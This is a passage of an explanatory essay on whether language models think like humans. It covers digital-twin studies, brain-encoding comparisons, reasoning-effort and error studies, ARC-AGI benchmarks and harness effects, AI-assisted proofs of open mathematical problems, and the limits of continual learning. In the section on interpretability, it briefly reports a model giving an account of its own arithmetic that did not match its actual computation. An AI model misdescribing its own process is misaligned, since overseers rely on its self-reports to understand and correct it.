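Language models can predict the average results of experiments whose results they have not been given. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues showed this in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, published in 2026. In a version released in 2024, they asked GPT-4 to predict how people would respond in 70 survey experiments, and the effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. Predicting average effects might be enough for a researcher choosing between two campaign messages. Predicting how one voter will respond to a message is much harder, because the model has to capture the individual quirks that cancel out in an average.

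In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate specific individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The model matched about 69 per cent of the person's answers. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81 per cent of their earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's headline result, a *normalised accuracy* of 85 per cent.

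The 85 per cent figure is not the share of answers the model got right. A model given only each person's basic demographic details reached 71 per cent, so although the interviews helped, most of the score came from patterns in how demographically similar people tend to answer.

#### High accuracy, little insight

If 90 per cent of people agree with a statement, a model that predicts "agree" for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time but identifies none of the people who disagree. Correlation reveals this failure because it measures whether the model predicts higher answers for the people who gave higher answers.

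*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, reports both accuracy and correlation. A *digital twin* is a model that imitates a particular person using data about them, in this case their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 19 new studies, the twins were about 75 per cent accurate, no better than models given only demographic details. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated, which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people (0.2² = 0.04). This correlation was higher than with demographic details alone, so the twins had learned a little about individuals from the detailed data.

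People's own inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their answers. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.8, even a model that knew everyone's long-run average answer could expect a correlation of at most √0.8, or about 0.89, with the answers from one occasion. That is so far above 0.2 that inconsistency can't be the main explanation for such weak results unless people's answers are close to random.

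A model can score above 100 per cent on normalised accuracy by being more consistent than the person it imitates. A woman who is torn over a yes-or-no question might answer yes 80 per cent of the time. If she answers twice, she agrees with herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. A model that also answers yes 80 per cent of the time, independently of her, is a perfect replica of her on this question and matches her 68 per cent of the time. A model that *always* answers yes matches her 80 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 80/68, or about 118 per cent. A person's agreement with herself is therefore a useful benchmark, but not an upper limit on how often a model can match her.

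#### Continuing a scientist's work

Survey answers reveal little about how somebody thinks. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used scientific papers instead. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each introduction. They gave models a researcher's earlier work and asked them to tackle the problem of a later paper, on a new topic, as that researcher would. The new topic made it harder for models to succeed by copying the researcher's favourite methods or phrases.

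Another language model, GPT-5-nano, scored the results from 1 to 5. One question was whether the model had started from the same kind of premise as the researcher. On this question, Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 without any information about the researcher, 2.74 with a different researcher's papers and 3.02 with the right researcher's papers. Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 3.51, 3.28 and 3.51. The wrong researcher's papers lowered both models' scores, while the right researcher's papers did not raise them. The right papers did help slightly with avoiding approaches that the researcher had criticised in the past. Giving Llama the researcher's other papers on the *new* topic helped much more, raising its premise score to 3.55.

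These models could propose a plausible approach to the problem, but they learned little about how scientists' approaches differ. The test also has weaknesses. An introduction is a tidy account written after the work is done, often with help from colleagues and reviewers. A small language model may also not be a good judge of intellectual style. Even when Gu and colleagues gave Llama the researcher's real reasoning, it scored only 3.77, so the scale may leave little room for a good imitation to stand out.

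### What a match in behaviour can establish

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, describe Centaur as at most *weakly equivalent* to people, their term for systems whose outputs match. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether Centaur's success in predicting choices is evidence about the mechanisms of human thought. Oh and Gobet, who defend models of this kind against the charge that they rely on shortcuts, agree that the models don't explain how a person reaches a choice. They recommend using them to estimate how predictable people are, so that psychologists can measure their theories against that estimate. Evidence that a model replicates the process of human thought has to come from elsewhere, such as comparisons of its internal activity with brain recordings.

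A mismatch in behaviour doesn't rule out a shared process either. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 draws heavily on educated people from rich Western countries. People from elsewhere might answer questions about blame or fairness differently, but they would presumably still think the way other humans do. A machine with unusual experience could also behave differently while sharing the human process. Mistakes that no human group makes, such as never noticing that an option has stopped giving rewards, are harder to explain by differences in experience.

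Most of these experiments are the wrong test of whether models can match human competence. CogGym gives a model no credit for a better judgement than the average participant's, and a digital twin loses points for correcting a mistake that the person it imitates would have made. Richardson and colleagues suspect that machines optimised only on their outputs will approach human-level intelligence but not reach it, because finished work leaves out the failed attempts through which people learn. They offer this as a conjecture to test. If it is a claim about ability, and not only about what counts as intelligence, one test would be to give machines problems that nobody has solved.

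## Whether models reach human answers by human means

To test for process replication, researchers first need to say what counts as the same process. Many use three levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. For a system that adds 36 and 59, they are:

- The *computational* level is the problem the system solves, which here is finding the sum of two numbers.
- The *algorithmic* level is the method. One person adds 6 and 9 and carries the 1, while another adds 60 to 36 and takes 1 away.
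- The *implementational* level is the hardware that carries out the method, such as neurons or transistors.

Several methods can solve the same problem, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out, so a system that gives human answers may not reach them the way humans do. Language models and brains run on different hardware, so the claim that models replicate human thought processes is mostly about the algorithmic level, meaning the steps that lead to an answer, where the evidence is indirect. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing the methods that cognitive scientists developed for human minds, which are just as hard to observe directly.

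### Predicting a brain from a model

One approach is to ask whether a model's internal activity resembles a brain's. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used recordings of nine people listening to stories from the Moth Radio Hour, a storytelling programme. The recordings came from fMRI, a scanning method that follows blood flow in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. The comparison has four steps:

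1. A language model processes the transcript, with up to 20 words of context. For each word, researchers record the activity in one of the model's layers as a long list of numbers.
2. For each voxel, a regression finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best predicts its signal across 3,737 scans.
3. The same weights then predict the signal in 291 scans that the regression has not used.
4. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real signals and divide it by a ceiling.

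The ceiling is an estimate of how well other people's brain activity predicts the same voxel. If the model's predictions correlate with the signal at 0.2, and predictions from other listeners correlate with it at 0.4, the model scores 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Dividing by the ceiling adjusts for noise in the scans, which no model could predict.

A high score shows that the model's activity contains information related to the brain's. It doesn't show that the model and the brain use this information in the same way, or even that the information concerns meaning. It could be, for example, how rare each word is, which may affect both a listener's brain and a model's activity.

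Earlier studies reviewed in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that brain scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Oota and colleagues found that the rise stops early. In one family of models, the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions scored the same, 0.07 higher than the 1.5-billion version. Compressing the models damaged their handling of grammar and of connections between sentences, but mostly left their brain scores unchanged. Past a modest size, then, a model's capability can change without affecting how well it matches the brain.

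Even the earlier rise may be partly an artefact, because larger models produce longer lists of numbers, which give the regression more predictors even if the model is untrained. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) corrects for this by comparing each trained model with an untrained one of the same size. After the correction, larger models predicted the brain data less well. The benefit of training also levelled off after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens, a tiny part of a normal pretraining run.

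*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a stricter test, using recordings from electrodes and magnetic sensors. Each model had to predict brain activity better than several decoys, such as random numbers or the model's own activity shifted in time so that it no longer matched the words. No model beat the best decoy in any of 414 comparisons. This is a useful warning about scores without such controls, but only 35 of the comparisons gave a positive correlation, so there may have been little in these data for the models to predict. Another part of the test compared patterns across brain sites. It usually matched two recordings of the same brain, but in one dataset it failed to match different people's brains to each other, so a model could fail it and still be working in a human way.

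Listening to a story also involves little of the reasoning that matters for superhuman AI. Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT has found that the brain's language areas respond strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic or logic problems. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do sums and play chess. A match between a model and the language areas is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons as people do.

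The brain's separation of language from thought doesn't show that a system trained on language lacks the machinery of thought, although some sceptics go so far as to infer this. A network trained on text might develop its own separate machinery for reasoning. *Human-like learning in reasoning models* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues) looked for a resemblance outside language by comparing a reasoning model with people who learned unfamiliar games during fMRI scans. The model's activity resembled the players' brain activity, but *Learning to Play, Thinking Like Us* (Lynn, 2026) explains that the resemblance came from how the model perceived the game, not from how it planned.

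### Thinking time

Psychologists have long used the time people take over a problem as a clue to how they solve it. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave people and models seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logic and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers measured a model's effort by the number of tokens it wrote before answering, rather than by its running time, which depends on the computer (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

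The models produced their longest reasoning on the problems that took people longest. For DeepSeek-R1, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 between people's times and the length of the model's reasoning within one kind of problem. That accounts for about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Between kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97. This second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only seven points and almost any solver would find simple sums easier than ARC puzzles.

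Psychologists argued over the result. Ivan Vankov and colleagues pointed out that models sometimes write at length about 2 + 2, which suggests a habit of wordiness. Marin Dujmović objected that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism, and compared the two systems to a bird and a car. To extend his comparison, both take longer over a longer journey, though they move by different means. De Varda and colleagues largely accept this point. They argue that humans and models are alike in spending their effort sensibly, not that they share an algorithm. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) likewise explains that systems that work differently inside can divide their effort in similar ways if each has adapted to the same task.

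Comparing people with models can show whether they use the same method only if some problems are harder by one method than by another. Sums with carrying are an example, because carrying adds a step to column addition but not to counting upwards. Hu and Wang found that people took longer over sums with carrying when the sums were in digits, but not reliably longer when they were in words. The larger of the two models they tested, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern in the length of its reasoning, but the smaller one did not. This is better evidence of a shared method than the overall correlations, though the model could have learned column addition from worked examples in its training text.

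But imitating such text doesn't seem to be enough. Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment in which models learned to copy the written reasoning of other models that had been through reinforcement learning. The imitating models kept the style, but their average correlation with human solving times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the originals. A natural explanation is that the similarity to people comes from the problems themselves, because reinforcement learning pushes a model to put effort where a problem requires it and people have learned to do the same.

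The similarity also depends on the task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports it for problems that ask for the likelier explanation of some events. It held after the researchers corrected for question length, which matters because people take longer to read longer questions. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 made-up words and found no general correspondence across models, although OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more about the words that people took longer over. People presumably react to the sound and spelling of a made-up word without working through steps that a model could write out.

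### Shared mistakes

Mistakes usually reveal more about a method than correct answers do. Consider the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers." Many people accept it because the conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid, since by the same reasoning cats would be flowers. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models make this kind of mistake too. Like people, the models judged validity more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones.

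This *belief bias* could have different causes in people and models. Most arguments in a model's training text have true conclusions, so a true conclusion is a likely continuation. People may use what they know about the world as a shortcut because checking the logic is hard. In both explanations, prior knowledge interferes with judging an argument's logical form, which is a real but very broad similarity.

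Mistakes that models share with people can also disappear with further training. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that as OpenAI's models grew larger, they began to give people's intuitive wrong answers to trick questions like the bat-and-ball puzzle, and that ChatGPT then stopped giving them. If a mistake can appear and disappear within one family of models, it is a poor guide to whether those models are built to think like people.

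#### Programs that make the same mistake

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined thousands of wrong answers to ARC puzzles. For each puzzle, they started with a short program that solves it. They showed a language model someone's wrong answer and asked it to edit a few lines of the program so that the program would produce that answer. They ran every edited program and kept only those that produced the wrong answer they were meant to reproduce.

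In one puzzle, every shape should turn blue except the odd one out, which should turn red. The most common wrong answer matched a program that turned the rightmost shape red. This rule works for the first two examples but not the third, so people who used it had apparently settled for a rule that fitted most of the examples.

The method produced a matching program for 49 per cent of people's wrong answers. For two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was 51 to 63 per cent, depending on the model and how much reasoning it was set to do. The programs showed that people and models make similar mistakes. Both tended to adopt rules that were simpler than the correct one, and rules that explained only some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was to base a choice on the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. This accounted for 45 per cent of the human errors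 that the programs could reproduce, and 43 to 64 per cent of the models'. GPT-OSS-120B used simpler rules when it was set to reason less.

But the models didn't struggle with the same puzzles as people. The correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34. Between models it was 0.49 to 0.82, though three of the four were GPT-OSS-120B at different settings. The models' errors were also more likely to involve unnecessary arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while people more often left out a drawing or colouring step.

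LeGris and colleagues note that their programs represent the rule somebody may have applied, not how they arrived at it. Several programs often give the same wrong answer. The study is evidence that people and models settle for similar kinds of rules. That similarity is closer to the algorithmic level than a match in scores, but people and models could still search for those rules in entirely different ways.

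### Mitchell's case for an alien intelligence

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the differences matter more than the similarities. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she accepts the common description of AI as an alien intelligence and says it learns and reasons very differently from people. She compares how companies test their models to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to answer arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was watching the questioner for unconscious signals to stop. Mitchell wants researchers to look for similar tricks behind good test scores.

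Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models 480 simplified ARC puzzles, with numbers standing for the colours in the grids, and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. OpenAI's o3 solved about 76 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for people. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was either wrong or not the one the puzzle's designers intended, compared with about 7 per cent for people.

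In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. The rule fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. A person looking at a picture could not have thought of this rule, because the picture contains no colour numbers.

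That difference between pictures and numbers is also the main weakness of the comparison. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given only the numbers would use similar rules. They also could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers. When the models received pictures, o3 solved only 29 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. So the models sometimes found the human rule but failed to apply it, which is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that they don't form human concepts. Newer models may be better at both stating the rules and solving the puzzles.

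In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell gives two further examples. The first uses letter puzzles, such as how to change "pqrs" if "abc" changes to "abd". When she and Martha Lewis gave a reordered alphabet to use in the puzzles, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models they tested did substantially worse. In the second, *Embers of Autoregression*, by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, shows that GPT-4 was more likely to fail at a task when the correct answer was unusual text. For example, it decoded a simple cipher 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was unlikely, although the steps were the same.

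People also find a familiar message easier to decode, since they can guess the rest of it. But someone who knows how to shift each letter back through the alphabet can decode an odd sentence too, though more slowly. McCoy and colleagues later found that o1, an early reasoning model, was much better at such tasks but still did worse on unusual text. The size of this gap between familiar and unusual text is a reasonable measure of how much a model relies on familiarity where a person would follow a procedure.

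### Inside a sum

Researchers can also examine the inside of a model much more closely than they can examine a living brain. In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the team asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described adding the columns and carrying the 1, which did not match the process they had traced.

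Neel Nanda and colleagues found a stranger method in 2023, in a small network that they had trained to add numbers on something like a clock face with 113 hours. The network treated each number as an angle and combined the angles with rules from trigonometry, including

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Children don't learn to add this way. The network had learned a method that suits its hardware, which can multiply and add many numbers at once in very little time.

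Claude's method is less alien, because people also estimate sums and check the last digit, and they usually can't explain how they know that 6 and 9 make 15. But the mismatch between Claude's method and its explanation matters more widely, because several of the studies above depend on what models write. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rules matched the models' answers in over 90 per cent of the cases they checked, but a rule can match an answer without having produced it. De Varda told MIT News that written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the real computation probably happens in an abstract form inside the model.

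Simple sums are among the few cases anyone has traced in such detail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that methods for explaining models are still far from accounting for all their abilities. Nobody can yet look inside a current model, or a mathematician's brain, and see how it proves a theorem.

### When the process matters to a forecast

Overall, the evidence gives little support to the claim that language models replicate the process of human thought. Models share some broad features with people, such as spending more effort on harder problems and settling for rules that are too simple, but most of these similarities could arise because both face the same problems. Where researchers have been able to look for the specific methods models use, they have found some human methods and some that no person uses.

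How models reach their answers matters little for steps 3 and 4 of the argument for superhuman AI, which require only that models match human competence. Beger and colleagues say that non-humanlike reasoning is sometimes desirable, for instance to find patterns that people have missed in protein sequences.

How a model reaches its answers matters when a forecaster uses its results on one task to predict its results on another. People make this inference about each other all the time. Someone who passes a law exam can probably notice when a client has misunderstood a question, because in people these abilities tend to go together. A model may have passed the exam in a different way, so its score is a weaker guide to how well it would do the rest of a lawyer's work. Mitchell gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within about five years.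 Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists, even though AI systems could beat doctors on tests of reading scans.

If models reach answers by an unfamiliar process, forecasts are less certain, but superhuman AI isn't necessarily further away. Suppose a model can do nine of the ten tasks in a job. A person who had mastered nine would probably learn the tenth at a predictable speed, and a forecaster could expect the same of a model that learned as people do. If models learn differently, the tenth task might take them years, or the next model might do it without any special training.

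## New problems, original results and lasting learning

Sceptics have often expected that machine learning would never match some part of human thought. Many named the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and others named originality or learning that lasts beyond a single conversation. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and beat typical human players at puzzle games that were new to the systems. But they still don't learn on the job as a new employee does.

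### Skill at acquiring skills

François Chollet objects that benchmarks measure only skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, his 2019 paper, proposed an alternative. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, summarises his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills on unknown tasks. If one student practises for a week and another for an hour, and both get the same mark, the second is the quicker learner. By the same reasoning, a chess engine that has practised on millions of games may have great skill but very little intelligence.

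Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, which use pairs of coloured grids, to measure this. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should be of little use. In 2024, when the puzzles had gone unbeaten for five years, he told The Decoder that systems like GPT-4o apply memorised patterns and fail once a problem contains "any amount of novelty". A few months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent, according to Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*, though it needed a great deal of computing. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that two people who attempted the private puzzles had scored 97 and 98 per cent. ARC Prize (2025) dates AI's move beyond pure memorisation to late 2024.

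A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. At least two untrained members of the public had solved each puzzle, but the best commercial model scored only 37.6 per cent by the end of that year, according to ARC Prize. Scores on this test also rose quickly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4 per cent in 2026. In December, Yi-Chia Chen won the annual competition with 91.25 per cent, using open-source AI without an internet connection, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard, so a respectable result doesn't require a large language model.

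Both of these tests hand the solver all the evidence at the start. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level,

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

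The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes 100 actions where that person took 10 scores 1 per cent, and one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them.

Every leading model scored below 1 per cent at the launch, but the squaring penalises wasted moves so heavily that this was less bad than it sounds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score only 48 per cent. Still, people could finish all the games, while models could finish hardly any. By the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent and Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions and 99.9 per cent when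 OpenAI's software carried its reasoning over from one request to the next.

### Two scores for one model

A model plays these games through a *harness*, the software that shows it each new position and determines what it can remember. In the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it had chosen to write down. OpenAI had described how GPT-5.6 Sol, in such a setup, lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning and replaces the older parts of a long record with a summary. The table combines results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with later ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

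| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The higher score is the closer comparison with people, because a person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. It also fits Chollet's own rule. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out software that contains knowledge of the test but accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future AGI to succeed in the standard harness, where the model has to decide for itself what to note down for later. Keeping good notes is a real ability, and Astra was clearly worse at it than at playing the games. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard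 conditions with 81.2 per cent, so this weakness is shrinking too.

The row for "none" suggests that the retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation. At that setting Astra should have had little private reasoning to carry over, yet with the adapter it scored 34 points above its best result without it. Summarising the record, instead of cutting off its beginning, presumably accounts for much of that gain. Memory alone can't explain Astra's success either, because the same two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3 to only 38.3 per cent on the public games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the two models had played under different conditions. Under the same conditions as Sol, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still eight times Sol's score.

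Efficiency matters more to Chollet's definition than the number of games solved. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded, so it was surprised that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median person who finished the level. Astra was much less efficient with money. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. Even if it had covered all 135 games in the benchmark, that would be about $139 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

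#### How new were the games?

A company that knows the format of a test can train its models on similar puzzles, so that they gain skill through practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game before making a move, because the game used common mechanics. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model.

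Ning's result is a good reason to read "unknown tasks" narrowly. Astra had not seen the games on which ARC Prize tested it, but it may well have practised on games of that kind. This is still a large improvement since March, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game with a harness people had built for it, and zero on an unfamiliar game. Chollet's 2024 claim was about models that answered from memory, and it doesn't hold for late-2026 models. A version of it still holds for kinds of problem that nobody has thought to train on. ARC Prize also concedes that its games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and says it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

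Astra's notes are relevant to Yann LeCun's objection that language models lack an internal model of the world. Astra described the games in a compact shorthand of its own, recording where things were, which control moved what, and the order of its planned moves. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze, added others for combat and moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened. Something that predicts the effects of actions and is corrected by observation is a world model in the ordinary sense. LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to build AI around such models, can reply that a grid with exact rules is very unlike the physical world, which is continuous and full of irrelevant detail. The physical world has always been his main concern, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test it.

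### Proofs that nobody had found

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Turing answered that machines often took him by surprise. That was a weak answer, since a machine can surprise its owner with something that everyone else knows. Famous open problems in mathematics are a better test, because a proof of one would be new to everyone.

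#### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these problems concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to nearly all complex numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only at points whose real part is ½. If he was right, a simple estimate of how many primes there are up to x would never be far off, even though the primes appear disordered. Its error would grow hardly any faster than the square root of x. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, for example, and the estimate is too high by only about 1,700.

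He was right. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. A flawless proof of the wrong statement would be worthless, so besides checking the steps, volunteers took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library that experts had already vetted, and confirmed with two independent tools that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

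Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes six weeks of collaboration in which Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and worked out the arguments. TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* reports that, towards the end, Claude was making progress in areas where Alpöge had less expertise. He says that it "far outpaced" him, and he does not yet understand the whole proof. His steering may have been essential, since Anthropic had reported in August that Claude failed when asked to attempt the hypothesis, though it produced a weaker new result along the way. But good directions were not enough on their own, as number theorists had been suggesting approaches for 167 years.

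Despite the proof's length, it seems unlikely that the machine simply worked through more cases than any person could. Anthropic soon used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196*, a newsletter by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Most of the original length was evidently not needed for the argument.

#### The invariant subspace problem

In the second case, people contributed less to the search itself. The problem is about operators, which turn one vector into another. In a space with complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every linear operator has some nonzero vector that it only multiplies by a number. The line through that vector is an *invariant subspace*, because the operator keeps every vector on the line within that line.

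Such a vector may not exist in a space with infinitely many dimensions. One example is the space of infinite lists of numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum, with an operator that moves every entry one place to the right and puts a zero in front. The only list this operator merely rescales is the list of all zeros, but it still has an invariant subspace, the set of lists that begin with zero. For decades mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on such a space, called a Hilbert space, has a closed invariant subspace besides the trivial ones (the zero vector alone and the entire space).

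The answer is no. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* recounts how Claude found the counterexample. OpenAI had posted a draft in September that settled a weaker problem. Claude read it on 5 November and had the proof by 14 November. It built the operator as the limit of a series of operators on larger and larger finite spaces, linked by very small disturbances, and then showed that an invariant subspace would lead to a contradiction. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

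Anthropic warned in its own files that no automatic check had established whether the Lean statement was the famous problem or an easier one. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced each term back to its definition and found that the statement was the famous problem. The proof also passed three separate checking programs. In 2023, the mathematician Per Enflo and C. W. Neville had each posted papers that reached the opposite conclusion about Hilbert spaces. Enflo had found a counterexample for a broader class of spaces in the 1970s. So the text a model could have learned from contained wrong answers to this question.

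#### Which theories these proofs refute

The proofs refute the claim that a system trained on human writing can produce only what people already know. Nobody knew how to prove either result, so the proofs also refute the stronger version of Lovelace's claim, that a machine can do only what somebody knows how to tell it to do.

A more careful sceptic could say that the models recombine familiar ideas. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating gives this view some support in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, where he says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things people had "toyed with" but never put together. But his first impression of the full proof was that its ideas were completely different. Even if recombination explained all of it, much of human mathematics would count as recombination too.

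The new results don't contradict the theorem of Zhang and colleagues that a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher, because current models also learn from rewards. They don't contradict Gödel's theorem either, but the new proofs make it very hard to believe that incompleteness keeps machines from doing the mathematics people care about.

Whether machines can be original in a broader sense remains an open question. Riemann noticed a pattern worth spending 167 years on, which neither Claude nor Alpöge had to do. People chose both problems and had written down precisely what would count as a solution. Lean also checked each of the models' attempts quickly and infallibly, a check that researchers in most subjects never get. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is planning a fourth test, ARC-AGI-4, for what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones.

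Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, told the Associated Press that he accepted the Riemann proof but did not yet understand it (Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). Whether Claude understands the proof is Searle's question again, which no mathematical proof will settle.

### Why a deployed model doesn't learn from its work

Suppose a lawyer corrects a model's reading of a contract. The correction becomes part of the conversation's text, and the model takes it into account for the rest of that conversation. But the model's parameters stopped changing when its developers finished training it, so it may make the same mistake in the next conversation.

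Developers could keep training a model while people use it. One obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two, and found that it quickly lost the first skill. The same parameters store everything a network has learned, so adjusting them for a new lesson can spoil old ones. Another obstacle is that millions of people use the same parameters, so a model that learned from its users could reveal one person's secrets to others, or pass on something a malicious user had taught it. Each change to the parameters would also make the developer's earlier safety tests less informative.

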